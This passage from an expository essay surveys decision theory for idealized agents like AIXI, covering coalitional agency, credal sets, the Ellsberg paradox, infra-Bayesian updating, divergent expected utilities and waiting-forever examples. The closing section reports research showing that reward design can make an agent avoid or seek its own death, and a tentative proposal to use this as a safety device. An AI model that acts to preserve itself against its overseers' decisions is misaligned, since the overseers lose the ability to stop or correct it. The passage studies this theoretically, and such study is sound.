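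*On The Independence Axiom* offers another example, from a research programme called ergodicity economics. Suppose a bet raises your wealth by 50 per cent or cuts it by 40 per cent, with equal probability. Your expected wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, but one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had, so if you keep staking everything you will almost certainly go broke in the long run. The essay recommends maximising the long-run growth rate instead of expected wealth. It treats this as a violation of independence, because the right way to value money then depends on how wealth grows. For bets that compound, however, maximising growth is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of wealth, which is an ordinary expected utility and satisfies the axiom.

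### Ngo's coalitions

Richard Ngo, an independent researcher formerly at OpenAI, extends the idea of conflicting interests to all intelligent agents. In 2025 he proposed a theory called *coalitional agency*, in which an agent consists of subagents that cooperate and compete, and that are themselves made of smaller subagents. He wants a theory that applies equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and countries. He thinks expected utility works well for one-off choices among fixed options but badly for agents that form new concepts as they learn, because it separates beliefs from goals, and both change when the concepts change.

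Ngo asks what would happen if several expected utility maximisers merged. A theorem of the economist John Harsanyi shows that, under plausible conditions, the merged agent can maximise expected utility only if its utility function is a weighted sum of theirs. Suppose Alice and Bob each value cake in proportion to the amount they get. Depending on the weights, the merged agent will give every cake to Alice, give every cake to Bob, or not care who gets them. Alice and Bob might prefer to toss a coin for control, but an expected utility maximiser never ranks a coin toss between two options above both options. Garrabrant's rule allows this. If there is one cake and Alice or Bob is certain to get it, the product of Alice's and Bob's expected utilities is 0, while a fair toss gives each an expected utility of 0.5 and a product of 0.25.

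The cake example is weaker than it looks, because it depends on a tenth cake being worth as much as the first. If each extra cake is worth less than the last, maximising a weighted sum will usually mean dividing the cakes. And if the tenth cake is worth as much as the first, Alice should be happy to get all the cakes half the time.

Ngo replies that such agreements are too fragile. Alice can exaggerate how much she wants cake, and whoever loses the coin toss has a reason to break the agreement. He therefore expects subagents to agree on a procedure that leaves each with some control and rewards them for following it honestly. For example, when two people share a cake, one can cut it and the other can choose a piece. He suggests that subagents within a single mind could make predictions through a betting market, bid for the right to carry out plans, and vote on goals. He calls these ideas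 a rough sketch and has not proved that subagents would settle on such an arrangement.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) presents a more formal theory of agents made of subagents. It treats an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes and defines the utility of an outcome as the logarithm of its probability. To combine subagents, it averages these logarithms and converts the result back into probabilities that sum to 1. Suppose one subagent gives three outcomes probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. With equal weights, the combined agent gives them about 0.31, 0.38 and 0.31, so the most likely outcome is the second, a compromise that neither subagent favoured. Averaging the probabilities directly would make it the least likely. The theory still uses a weighted average of utilities, but its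 agent spreads probability over several outcomes instead of always choosing the best one.

Ngo's objection is mainly about agents that have to learn new concepts, cannot foresee every situation and do not fully trust their own parts. Such an agent can benefit from a subagent that follows a crude rule of thumb, because the subagent may reject a clever plan whose flaw the planner cannot see. AIXI has none of these limits. Ngo expects coalitional agents and agents like AIXI to converge as they approach perfect performance, though he thinks this point lies well beyond what he would call superintelligence.

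## The view that one probability distribution is not enough

AIXI always uses a single probability distribution, the universal mixture, to predict what will happen next. An agent that cares about risk, like Buchak's, can keep this distribution and change only how it uses the probabilities to evaluate actions. Other critics think an ideal agent often has no good reason to pick one distribution and should use a set of them instead. Each action then has a range of expected utilities, so the agent also needs a new decision rule.

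### When the true world is not on the list

Learning theorists call a case realizable when the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. In that case, a Bayesian agent can eventually do about as well as if it had known the truth from the start, provided none of its early mistakes is permanent. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes a nonrealizable environment as one that the agent does not, or cannot, consider possible when it starts to learn. The usual guarantees do not cover such an environment.

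In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel (writing as Diffractor) regard the realizable case as usually no more than a toy model. The world contains the agent and other agents that may be more complex, so no model that fits inside the agent can describe the world completely. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* gives the example of Alice, who predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, so her simulation never ends. AIXI has the same problem in a world that contains another AIXI, because AIXI is not among its own hypotheses.

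Matolcsi (2023), in *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, shows that an agent can do well in a long list of environments and still fail in one that is not on the list. Suppose that every environment on the list works like a row of slot machines, where each observation is an independent random draw whose odds depend only on the latest action. A policy could choose a good action unless the observations so far have alternated perfectly between 0 and 1, in which case it chooses a bad one. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, 20 draws in a row fit a given alternating pattern about once in a million times. The policy therefore loses almost nothing in any environment on the list, but it chooses the bad action forever in an environment where the observations always alternate.

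Nobody would design this policy, and an agent that maximises expected utility would not follow it if it knew that its actions had no effect on its observations. But Matolcsi also gives an example of such an agent that is unsure whether its actions matter. Its observations begin to spell out a message in Morse code, promising a long run of rewards if it keeps choosing the action that reduces its immediate reward for a while. The agent complies but gets no reward, and then receives a new message with an apology and a bigger promise. If its prior gives enough weight to worlds in which such messages are true, and very little to other worlds that contain Morse code, it will keep complying for a substantial part of its life.

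That prior is contrived, and Matolcsi thinks AIXI's simplicity prior is less likely to be misled by the messages. A theorem by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane also suggests this. If every even bit of a sequence is 1, and the odd bits follow any pattern, even one that no program can compute, the universal prior still learns to predict the even bits. When Matolcsi wrote, nobody had shown whether this remains true if the even bits are 1 only with some fixed probability. So the complaint against AIXI is mostly that nobody can guarantee it will do well in a world outside its list. Nobody has shown that it generally does badly there.

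People seem to manage without a complete list. Someone who has learned that a hot stove burns will stop touching it, however little they know about the rest of the universe. Diffractor and Vanessa Kosoy want hypotheses that are partial in this way. Their example is "every other bit is a 0", which leaves the remaining bits unspecified. It corresponds to the set of all probability distributions in which every other bit is certain to be 0, rather than to any single distribution. The agent gives the remaining bits no single probability, which is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. In the AXRP interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Kosoy said that she took such sets from the theory of imprecise probability, which decision theorists and economists had mostly used for other purposes.

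### The Ellsberg paradox

The classic case for Knightian uncertainty is a puzzle Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 white ones. A second urn also holds 100 balls, each black or white, but you aren't told how many there are of each. You can bet on the colour of a ball drawn from either urn, for the same prize.

Many people would rather bet on the known urn than the unknown one, both when betting on black and when betting on white. No single probability distribution fits both preferences. The first implies that black has a probability below 0.5 in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same for white, but the two probabilities have to add up to 1.

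Hill (2018), in *Decision under Uncertainty*, shows how this conflicts with Savage's sure-thing principle, a relative of the independence axiom. Under this principle, a choice between two bets should not depend on what they pay in the cases where they pay the same.

| Bet | Both balls black | Known black, unknown white | Known white, unknown black | Both balls white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, known urn | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
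| Black, unknown urn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| White, known urn | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| White, unknown urn | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two bets on black pay the same in the outer columns, and so do the two bets on white, so only the middle columns should matter. In those columns, a bet on black from the known urn pays the same as a bet on white from the unknown urn, and a bet on black from the unknown urn pays the same as a bet on white from the known urn. Anyone who prefers the known urn when betting on black should therefore prefer the unknown urn when betting on white.

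A Bayesian can still recognise that the urns differ. If she draws ten black balls in a row from an urn, putting each one back, she should greatly change her estimate if the urn is the unknown one and not change it at all if the urn is the known one. But as Hill points out, this difference has no effect on a single bet. A Bayesian who thinks black and white are equally likely in the unknown urn will be indifferent between the urns, however little evidence she has for that opinion. If it is reasonable to let the amount of evidence affect a choice, Ellsberg's bettors have not made a mistake.

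Later experiments confirmed Ellsberg's pattern. But Hill notes that people tend to prefer the unknown urn when there are ten possible colours instead of two, so the pattern is not a general dislike of the unknown.

### Maximin expected utility

A credal set is a set of probability distributions that represents one state of belief. Theorists usually require it to be closed and convex, where convex means that if the set contains two distributions, it also contains every weighted average of them. For the unknown urn, Hill uses a set in which the probability of black can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7.

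The rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler derived in 1989 values an option $f$ by its lowest expected utility over the credal set $C$:

$$V(f) = \min_{p \in C} \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)]$$

This rule is called maximin expected utility. A bet on black from the unknown urn is worth 0.3, because the probability of black might be as low as 0.3. A bet on white is also worth 0.3, because the probability of black might be as high as 0.7. Either bet on the known urn is worth 0.5, so the rule gives Ellsberg's choices.

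In the earlier example, the safe action yields 0.6, and the risky one yields 1 in environment A and nothing in environment B. Suppose a maximin expected utility agent knows only that the probability of A lies between 0.5 and 0.9. The risky action has an expected utility of 0.5 at worst, so the agent takes the safe one. AIXI, which assigned A a probability of 0.7, took the risk. If the range were 0.65 to 0.75, the risky action would have an expected utility of 0.65 at worst, and the maximin agent would also take it. When the maximin agent knows the exact probability, it chooses as AIXI does, whereas Buchak's cautious agent refuses the gamble even when it knows that the probability of A is exactly 0.7.

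Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms, the agent still has complete and transitive preferences, and still satisfies continuity. Two weaker conditions take the place of independence:

- Certainty independence: mixing two options with the same *sure* payoff, at the same odds, does not change which is preferred.
- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two options, it likes a mixture of them at least as much as either.

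Mixing an option with a sure payoff does not change which distribution in the set gives the lowest expected utility, because the sure payoff adds the same amount under every distribution. Mixing it with another uncertain option can change this, because one option may do well under the distributions where the other does badly.

A coin whose bias is completely unknown shows the break with independence. The probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. A bet that pays 1 on heads is worth 0, because the coin might always land tails, and a bet on tails is worth 0 for the opposite reason. Now suppose that a fair lottery decides which of the two bets the agent gets. If the probability of heads is $p$, its chance of winning is

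$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,(1-p) = 0.5$$

whatever $p$ is, so the lottery is worth 0.5. Independence rules this out. The agent is indifferent between heads and tails, so it should stay indifferent when we mix each of them half and half with a bet on tails. But heads mixed with tails is the lottery, worth 0.5, and tails mixed with tails is just the bet on tails, worth 0.

Instead of the minimum expected utility, an agent with a credal set can use a weighted average of the worst and best, as the economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested. If the risky action's expected utility ranges from 0.5 to 0.9, such an agent takes the safe action only if it gives the worst case more than three quarters of the weight. Truman Bewley proposed that the agent prefer one option to another only if that option has higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. His agent has no preference between the safe and risky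 actions, since the risky one is better under some distributions and worse under others. Its preferences satisfy independence but not completeness, so they have the kind of gap that Thornley defends. Hill says the main dispute between Bayesians and their critics is over how such agents behave in a series of choices.

### Why updating is difficult

An agent like AIXI makes a series of choices, so a theory of credal sets needs a rule for how the set changes with experience. The obvious method is to update each distribution in the set by Bayes' rule and then apply the maximin rule again. In the coin example, this method leads the agent to abandon its plan for an outcome it had valued less. Before the lottery, the agent plans to keep whichever bet it gets, and it values this plan at 0.5. Once the lottery gives it the bet on heads, it values that bet at 0 and will sell it for 0.1. It would do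 the same with the bet on tails, so it ends up with 0.1 for certain.

Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Appel introduced in 2020, includes an update rule that prevents this. The main idea is that the agent should remember how well it would have done under each distribution if it had observed something else.

Diffractor and Vanessa explain the idea with a game. The agent sees how a fair coin lands, then says "heads" or "tails". There are two possible environments, and the agent has no probabilities for them. In COPY, it gets 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it gets 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

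After tails, the agent should obviously say "tails", which helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. That leaves two plans for heads:

| Plan for heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 0.5 |

In each sum, the first number comes from tosses that land tails and the second from tosses that land heads. The better plan is to say "tails" whatever happens.

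Now the coin lands heads. Both environments gave heads a probability of 0.5, so Bayes' rule gives no reason to drop either. If the agent updates each one separately, saying "heads" is worth 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" is worth 0 in COPY and 1 in REVERSE HEADS. The worst case is 0 for either choice, so the agent no longer has any reason to follow its plan, and a bribe of 0.01 would persuade it to say "heads".

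### Scaled measures and offsets

To keep the lost information, infra-Bayesianism replaces each distribution in the credal set with a pair. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, who programmed a small agent of this kind, write the pair as $(\lambda\mu, b)$. Here $\mu$ is a probability distribution over histories, $\lambda$ is a scale factor, and $b$ is an offset, a fixed amount of utility. For a utility function $f$, the pair gives the value

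$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f] + b$$

A set of such pairs that meets some technical conditions is an infradistribution. Its lower expectation is the smallest value that any pair in the set gives, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation. If every scale is 1 and every offset is 0, this rule is maximin expected utility.

At the start of the coin game, both environments have a scale of 1 and an offset of 0. When the agent sees heads, it updates in three steps:

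1. It cuts each distribution down to the histories that fit the observation. Both environments gave heads a probability of 0.5, so both scales fall to 0.5.
2. It moves the expected utility of the histories it has just ruled out into the offset. Under its plan, tails would have contributed 0.5 in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, so these are the new offsets.
3. It shifts and rescales all the values together, so that a utility of 0 for certain is again worth 0 and a utility of 1 for certain is again worth 1.

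The first two steps fit into one formula. Let $L$ be 1 for histories that agree with the observation and 0 for all others, and let $g$ be the utility of each history under the agent's plan. Then

$$(\lambda\mu,\ b)\ \mapsto\ \bigl(\lambda\mu L,\ \ b + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)\,g]\bigr)$$

After the second step, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.5 × 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. Saying "tails" is worth 0.5 in COPY and 0.75 in REVERSE HEADS. These values match the table, so the agent still says "tails". The third step subtracts 0.25 from every value and doubles the result. The worst cases become 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so their order is unchanged. COPY now has an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS an offset of 0. The agent guards mainly against REVERSE HEADS, because its plan would have earned less there after tails.

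The method also stops the agent from selling its bet on the coin of unknown bias. When the lottery gives the agent the bet on heads, each possible bias $p$ gets a scale of 0.5 and an offset of $0.5(1-p)$, the value of the bet on tails it might have received instead. Keeping the bet is worth 0.5 whatever $p$ is. Selling it for 0.1 is worth only 0.05 if $p$ is 1, so the agent keeps it.

Each distribution's scale also reflects how well it predicted the evidence. If one distribution gave an observation a probability of 50 per cent and another 1 per cent, their scales fall to 0.5 and 0.01. With utilities between 0 and 1, the agent's next choice can then change the value of the second by at most 0.01. If the set contains only one pair, the offset adds the same amount to every option and does not affect the choice. In that case, the agent updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility.

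According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, this update is equivalent to one that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already described using different mathematics. Kosoy and Appel's main contribution was to combine it with reinforcement learning.

The agent's choice after heads depends on what it would have earned after tails, so it is a resolute agent in McClennen's sense, and philosophers who object to resolute choice will object to this too. Resoluteness is at least less of a burden for the infra-Bayesian agent than for one with Buchak's risk function, because the infra-Bayesian agent needs only one number for each distribution to account for the branches it has ruled out. However, that number depends on the agent's utilities. Unlike two AIXIs, two infra-Bayesian agents with the same experience may therefore have different beliefs if their goals differ.

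### Learning partial truths

So far the agent has a single credal set and no probabilities within it. A complete infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, each of which is a set, and a prior that gives each hypothesis a weight. Leaving the offsets aside, its value for a policy $\pi$ at the start is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_i w_i \min_{\mu \in C_i} \mathbb{E}_\mu^\pi[u]$$

The agent takes the worst case within each hypothesis $C_i$ and then averages over hypotheses with the weights $w_i$. If every hypothesis contains a single environment, the formula is the same as AIXI's. Aryal and colleagues distinguish a classical mixture, which has weights, from a Knightian mixture, which puts the members of several sets into one set.

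A hypothesis now only has to be true of the part of the environment it describes. Matolcsi illustrates the benefit with square-free numbers, which are not divisible by any square larger than 1. Suppose the agent gets a bad observation at every square-free position and a good one everywhere else (positions 4, 8, 9, 12 and so on). No environment with finitely many states produces this pattern reliably, so a Bayesian agent whose hypotheses all have finitely many states may be unprepared for it. Its policy could include a foolish action taken only in response to this pattern and still do well in every environment among its hypotheses.

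An infra-Bayesian agent can have the hypothesis that observations at multiples of 4 and of 9 are good, and that anything may happen elsewhere. This hypothesis is true but incomplete. It allows bad observations at two thirds of positions, and the real pattern has them at about 61 per cent. Suppose the agent loses 1 for each bad observation and 0.1 each time it takes the foolish action. In the worst case under the hypothesis, a sensible agent loses about 0.67 a turn. An agent that reacted foolishly to the square-free pattern would lose about 0.61 + 0.1 = 0.71 a turn. So a policy that does nearly as well as possible under the hypothesis cannot have this flaw, even though the agent has never considered square-free numbers.

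### The charge of pessimism

A common objection to maximin expected utility is that it is too cautious. If you know nothing about the unknown urn, Hill says, your credal set should apparently include every probability of black from 0 to 1. A bet on black is then worth 0, so you should prefer to bet on black from an urn with one black ball and 99 white ones, though hardly anyone would.

Hill replies that a credal set need not match the available information so exactly. A Bayesian's single distribution goes far beyond the evidence, so it would be odd to forbid the Bayesian's critic to do so at all. Someone whose probabilities for black run from 0.4 to 0.6 values the bet at 0.4 and would not choose the urn with one black ball instead.

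This makes it unclear what the set represents. You might use the narrow range because you believe extreme mixtures are unlikely, or because you do not mind uncertainty very much. Economists have proved that if two agents have the same utilities, one is more averse to uncertainty than the other exactly when its set contains the other's. A set therefore seems to mix belief with taste. Hill thinks this could matter in, say, climate policy, where experts are supposed to supply the facts and the public the values.

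A related complaint is that the worst case is nearly always dreadful, and planning around it would be foolish. For example, you might have a stroke in the next few seconds, or a meteor might hit the house. Kosoy replies that an infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only about what it has no way to learn. One of its hypotheses can be that the probability of a stroke is below some small number, and the agent can learn that this hypothesis is true.

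A hypothesis does not affect the agent's choice if every action has the same value under it. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.95 to the hypothesis that the probability of A is between 0.5 and 0.9, and a weight of 0.05 to the hypothesis that a meteor will destroy everything whatever the agent does. The safe action is worth 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.57, and the risky one 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.475. The meteor hypothesis lowers both values but does not change their order. If a farewell call before the impact would be worth 0.02, the agent will make it only if doing so lowers the value under the first hypothesis by less than about 0.001.

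This reply works only if the meteor is a separate hypothesis with its own weight. If it were an unweighted member of the same credal set, both actions would be worth 0 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. The theory has no rule for deciding which possibilities should get weights and which should go into a set together, although the agent's choices can depend heavily on this.

### Why assume a hostile world?

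Discussions of the theory often personify the worst case as Murphy, an adversary who sees the agent's policy and then picks the most harmful environment the hypothesis allows. No such adversary exists, and a reader of Kosoy and Appel's work asked why the agent should not assume the best case, since much of the mathematics would work equally well.

Kosoy answers that only assuming the worst case gives a guarantee. If one of the agent's hypotheses is true of the world, the agent will, given long enough to learn, get at least the expected utility that the hypothesis guarantees. It may well get more if the world is better than the worst case. Assuming the best case gives no similar guarantee. She also denies that taking an average is the modest alternative, because an agent that can actually run needs a prior over worlds that are easy to compute, and the real world is not one of them. The average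 therefore rests on a false assumption. The infra-Bayesian agent assumes only that the world has *some* simple properties that are easy to compute and useful to know.

The argument about priors is a good reason to use sets, but not to take their minimum, because Hurwicz's and Bewley's agents use sets too. The case for the minimum rests on the guarantee, but securing it can leave the agent worse off on average. The safe action does better than the risky one by 0.1 on average if the probability of A is really 0.5, but worse by 0.3 if it is 0.9. Someone who cares more about losing the 0.3 than gaining the 0.1 could reasonably take the risk, without claiming to know the probability.

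The agent can avoid some of this loss by having bold hypotheses as well as cautious ones. Suppose it cannot predict another agent's choices in detail but suspects that they are 1 slightly more often than 0. It can have a cautious hypothesis that leaves these choices open and a bold one on which 1 is more common. It can then bet on 1 from time to time and stop if it keeps losing. It profits if the bold hypothesis is true and loses little if that hypothesis is false.

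### The hot stove

Matolcsi's main objection is that an infra-Bayesian agent can behave strangely when things go well. In his example, the agent has learned that a hot stove burns. It is raining and the agent has stubbed its toe, as one would expect in a world run by an evil deity. Then the rain stops, and the agent finds a coin in its pocket. None of its hypotheses explains so much good luck, so it has no plan for the situation and no reason not to touch the stove.

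A reply to Matolcsi makes the problem precise with a small example. In terms of the story, suppose the agent loses 1 each turn it rains, nothing when the sun shines, and 0.1 each time it touches the stove. It knows nothing about the weather. One policy is never to touch the stove, and another is to touch it whenever the sun has just shone. In the worst case it rains every turn, so the agent loses 1 a turn under either policy, and the maximin rule ranks them equal. But if the sun always shines, the agent following the second policy burns its hand every turn for no benefit.

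An agent that maximises expected utility does not have this problem, provided it knows that touching the stove has no effect on the weather. If it gives sunshine a probability above zero, never touching the stove has the higher expected utility, because an improvement in any world with positive probability raises the average, even if it leaves the minimum unchanged.

As a remedy, Matolcsi considers adding hypotheses that limit how bad unexplained events are on average. But the average must be taken over some period. If the period is fixed, the world can produce longer and longer runs of good and bad luck until every such hypothesis is false. If the period is the agent's whole life, the agent cannot test the hypothesis until it is too late to use the result.

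The commenter who replied to Matolcsi proposed another remedy, requiring a policy that would still be best if a little random noise were added to the world. With noise, the sun sometimes comes out even in the worst case, so touching the stove is a mistake again. But the commenter then found that the requirement fails in general, because two hypotheses can both be true of the world and share no best policy. They ended by suggesting that an agent with enough hypotheses may have to touch the stove occasionally, since there is always some possible world in which doing so helps. Matolcsi accepts that every learner has to experiment, but still finds it odd that a change in the weather can remove the agent's reason to avoid a stove that has burned it many times.

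Matolcsi concludes that infra-Bayesianism improves somewhat on the classical theory, but that its guarantees for worlds outside the agent's list are still weak. In a companion review, which he describes as mostly critical, he adds that in early 2023 the theory had very few results that were true of infra-Bayesian agents but false or unproven for AIXI. He advised newcomers to work on the problem in their own way before studying Kosoy's solution.

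## Whether expected utility is well defined inside AIXI

AIXI can maximise expected utility only if every policy has an expected utility and some policy has the highest one. Hutter's original agent meets both conditions because its rewards have an upper limit and it discounts them, but a version of AIXI with another utility function may not. Even for the original agent, the probabilities in the universal mixture can add up to less than one, and the agent's choices can depend on the utility assigned to the missing probability.

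### Utility without an upper limit

AIXI considers infinitely many environments, so a policy's expected utility is an infinite sum. Each environment contributes its weight times the utility the policy would get there, and the sum is finite only if these contributions shrink fast enough. Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that a computable utility function gives finite sums if and only if it is bounded, meaning that all utilities lie between two fixed numbers. The agent in that proof submits a number to an unknown function and assigns a utility to the number that comes back. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the argument to agents that act and observe in turn, as AIXI does.

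The sums can diverge because a slightly longer program may produce an enormously larger utility. Four more characters, or 32 bits, divide a program's weight by about four billion, but they can change the number it prints from $10^3$ to $10^{10^{99}}$. The proof has four steps:

1. List all programs, and let $B(n)$ be the largest number that any of the first $n$ programs prints. For any computable function $f$, $B(n)$ is greater than $f(n)$ for infinitely many $n$, because a program early in the list can compute $f$ at a number far larger than its own position.
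2. Take a program that prints the number $N$, and turn it into an environment that reproduces everything the agent has seen so far and then supplies percepts worth at least $N$, whatever the agent does. Such percepts exist because utility has no upper limit, and a program can find them by searching.
3. The weight of the environment built from program $n$ is at least $1/g(n)$ for some computable function $g$, because AIXI's weights only halve with each extra bit of program.
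4. Since $B(n)$ is greater than $g(n)$ for infinitely many $n$, infinitely many of these environments each contribute at least 1, so the sum never settles on a finite value.

If utility has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is therefore infinite or undefined, and if it has no lower limit either, it is always undefined. In both cases, the agent cannot rank its policies. More experience does not help, because the second step works for any history. Discounting does not help if a single reward can be arbitrarily large, since an environment can give that reward at the next step. An agent that values only the logarithm of its reward has the same problem, because the logarithm of $B(n)$ still outgrows every computable function.

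de Blanc considers several remedies. The agent could have fewer hypotheses, or its utility could depend on something other than its percepts, though the sums might still diverge. It could also have an uncomputable utility function. In de Blanc's example, the utility of a sequence of percepts is the length of its shortest description, which is unbounded but grows slowly. This works if each program on a numbered list has half the weight of the one before. It fails with AIXI's own weights, because the total weight of all descriptions of a given length falls too slowly as the length increases.

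The simplest remedy is a bounded utility function, and the original AIXI has one. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, and its discount factors have a finite sum, so no history can be worth more than that sum. De Blanc's result matters for agents with other goals. In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen noticed that an unbounded utility function might not give a finite sum, and assumed a bounded one.

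The axioms of expected utility theory give a reason to bound utility. If utility has no upper limit, some gamble pays a utility of $2^n$ with probability $2^{-n}$ for every $n$. Each possible outcome adds 1 to the gamble's expected utility, which is therefore infinite. An agent that maximises expected utility would prefer any chance of this gamble, however small, to any sure payoff. This violates continuity, which requires some chance of the gamble to be exactly as good as the sure payoff. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, but anyone who wants the same axioms to hold for AIXI's gambles has to accept a bound.

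The drawback of a bounded utility function is that large numbers eventually stop mattering much. An agent that wants to save lives, for example, must reach a point where saving a billion more adds almost no utility. Some people will find this harder to accept than a violation of continuity.

Changing the decision rule may not avoid the problem. Buchak's cautious agent with $r(p) = p^2$ reduces a probability of $1/g(n)$ to $1/g(n)^2$, but $B(n)$ also outgrows $g(n)^2$, so the agent's risk-weighted sums also diverge. The result is a reason to bound utility or give up the universal prior, and it counts against Buchak's rule as much as against AIXI's.

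### An agent that waits forever

Even if every policy has a finite expected utility, there may be no best policy. Wyeth and Hutter describe an agent that can act or wait at each step and does not discount future rewards. It is rewarded only the first time it acts, and the reward is $1 - 1/t$ if that happens at step $t$. The reward is therefore 0.5 at step 2, 0.9 at step 10 and 0.99 at step 100. Whenever the agent plans to act, it could do better by waiting one step longer, but if it never acts, it gets nothing.

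This utility function is bounded but not continuous. (Continuity of a utility function over histories is a different condition from von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.) If a utility function is continuous, a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines the utility of the whole history. In the example, after an agent has waited a million steps, its utility will still be nearly 1 if it eventually acts and 0 if it never does.

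If the agent has finitely many actions and possible percepts, continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. There is an infinite sequence of policies whose values approach the upper limit on what policies can achieve. Infinitely many of these policies must begin with the same action. Among those, infinitely many must also respond in the same way to every possible first percept, and the same argument applies at each later step. The shared choices form a complete policy. If utility is continuous, the value of this policy equals the upper limit, so it is a best policy. In the example, utility is not continuous. The sequence consists of plans to act later and later, so the shared choices are to wait at every step, and the resulting policy is worth 0 instead of 1.

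Discounting makes the original AIXI's utility continuous, since everything after step $n$ can add no more than the sum of the remaining discount factors, which shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove in *Time Consistent Discounting* that a best policy exists in every environment if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factors have a finite sum. In their example, acting immediately earns a reward of 1/2, acting after one wait earns 2/3, after two waits 3/4, and so on. If the discount factor falls by 10 per cent a step, the first four discounted rewards are 0.5, 0.6, 0.6075 and 0.583, so the agent should wait twice and then act.

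The form of the discount also affects whether an agent keeps to its plans. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that always looks only two steps ahead. At the start, it plans to wait once and act at the next step. At the next step, waiting again looks better, so it never acts and never gets a reward. It has a best plan at every step but keeps replacing it. They prove that an agent avoids such reversals in every environment if and only if its later discount factors are proportional to the ones it started with. AIXI, as defined earlier, meets this condition because it uses the same factors $\gamma_k$ throughout its life.

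In *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, Mennen had used a similar example with a reward that approaches 1. The paper's remedies include requiring continuity and accepting a nearly optimal policy. For the second, the agent picks a small positive number at the start, chooses any policy whose expected utility is within that number of the supremum over all policies, and follows it permanently. If the number is 0.01, a plan to act at step 200 is good enough, because its reward is 0.995. The agent has to keep to its plan, because if it chose again at every step, it could always pick one that acted later.

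The waiting example involves no chance or ignorance, so any agent that prefers a larger sure reward to a smaller one has no best plan, including a maximin agent or Buchak's agent. The example therefore does not favour a rival to expected utility, but it does show that for some goals, an agent cannot be required to choose the best policy, because there isn't one.

### Hypotheses that stop predicting

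AIXI's hypotheses are programs, and a program may run forever without finishing its prediction. After some history, for example, it may assign probability 0.5 to a good percept and 0.3 to a poor one, then compute forever without assigning the remaining 0.2. No algorithm can identify every program with this defect, so AIXI includes them. Its mixture is therefore a semimeasure, whose probabilities for the next percept may add up to less than one. The shortfall, 0.2 in this example, is called the semimeasure loss.

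According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Hutter originally defined AIXI by calculating the value of a policy over the first $m$ steps and then letting $m$ grow without limit. *On the Computability of AIXI* shows that when probability is missing, this method does not maximise expected reward, because it in effect assumes that the agent survives forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 immediately, after which there are no more percepts, and another gives 0.1, after which the agent continues forever without reward. The original formula does not count the first action's reward, because the history ends, so AIXI chooses the second. Later work mostly uses the recursive value function, which values an action by its immediate reward plus the value of what follows. This function counts every reward received before a history ends, so it gives the first action a higher value.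 It also brings AIXI somewhat closer to being computable.

### Missing probability as a chance of death

The usual interpretation is that the missing probability is the agent's estimate of its chance of dying. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death as the point after which the agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that, under the recursive value function, dying is equivalent to entering a state that the agent can never leave and in which the reward is always 0. The formula therefore gives death a value of 0 without anyone having to specify it.

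Subtracting a constant from every reward can therefore change what the agent chooses. Suppose an agent that knows its environment can either live on with a reward of 0.6 at every step or take an action that ends its life. It prefers to live. If we subtract 1 from all the rewards, living gives -0.4 at every step while death is still worth 0, so the agent chooses to die. Martin and colleagues prove more generally that an agent avoids certain death if its rewards are never negative and some action has a positive value, and seeks death if its rewards are all negative. They tentatively propose negative rewards as a safety device, since the agent would destroy itself once it became capable enough, but they admit that a suicidal agent would itself be dangerous.

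Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem shows that adding the same number to every utility does not affect an agent's choices. The change to the rewards does affect them because it lowers utilities by different amounts. A long life loses 1 at every step, while death loses nothing. If the designer made death an explicit outcome and lowered its reward as well, the agent would still prefer to live. The reversal therefore does not count against expected utility, but it shows that whoever sets a reward scale also decides, perhaps without noticing, how bad death is.

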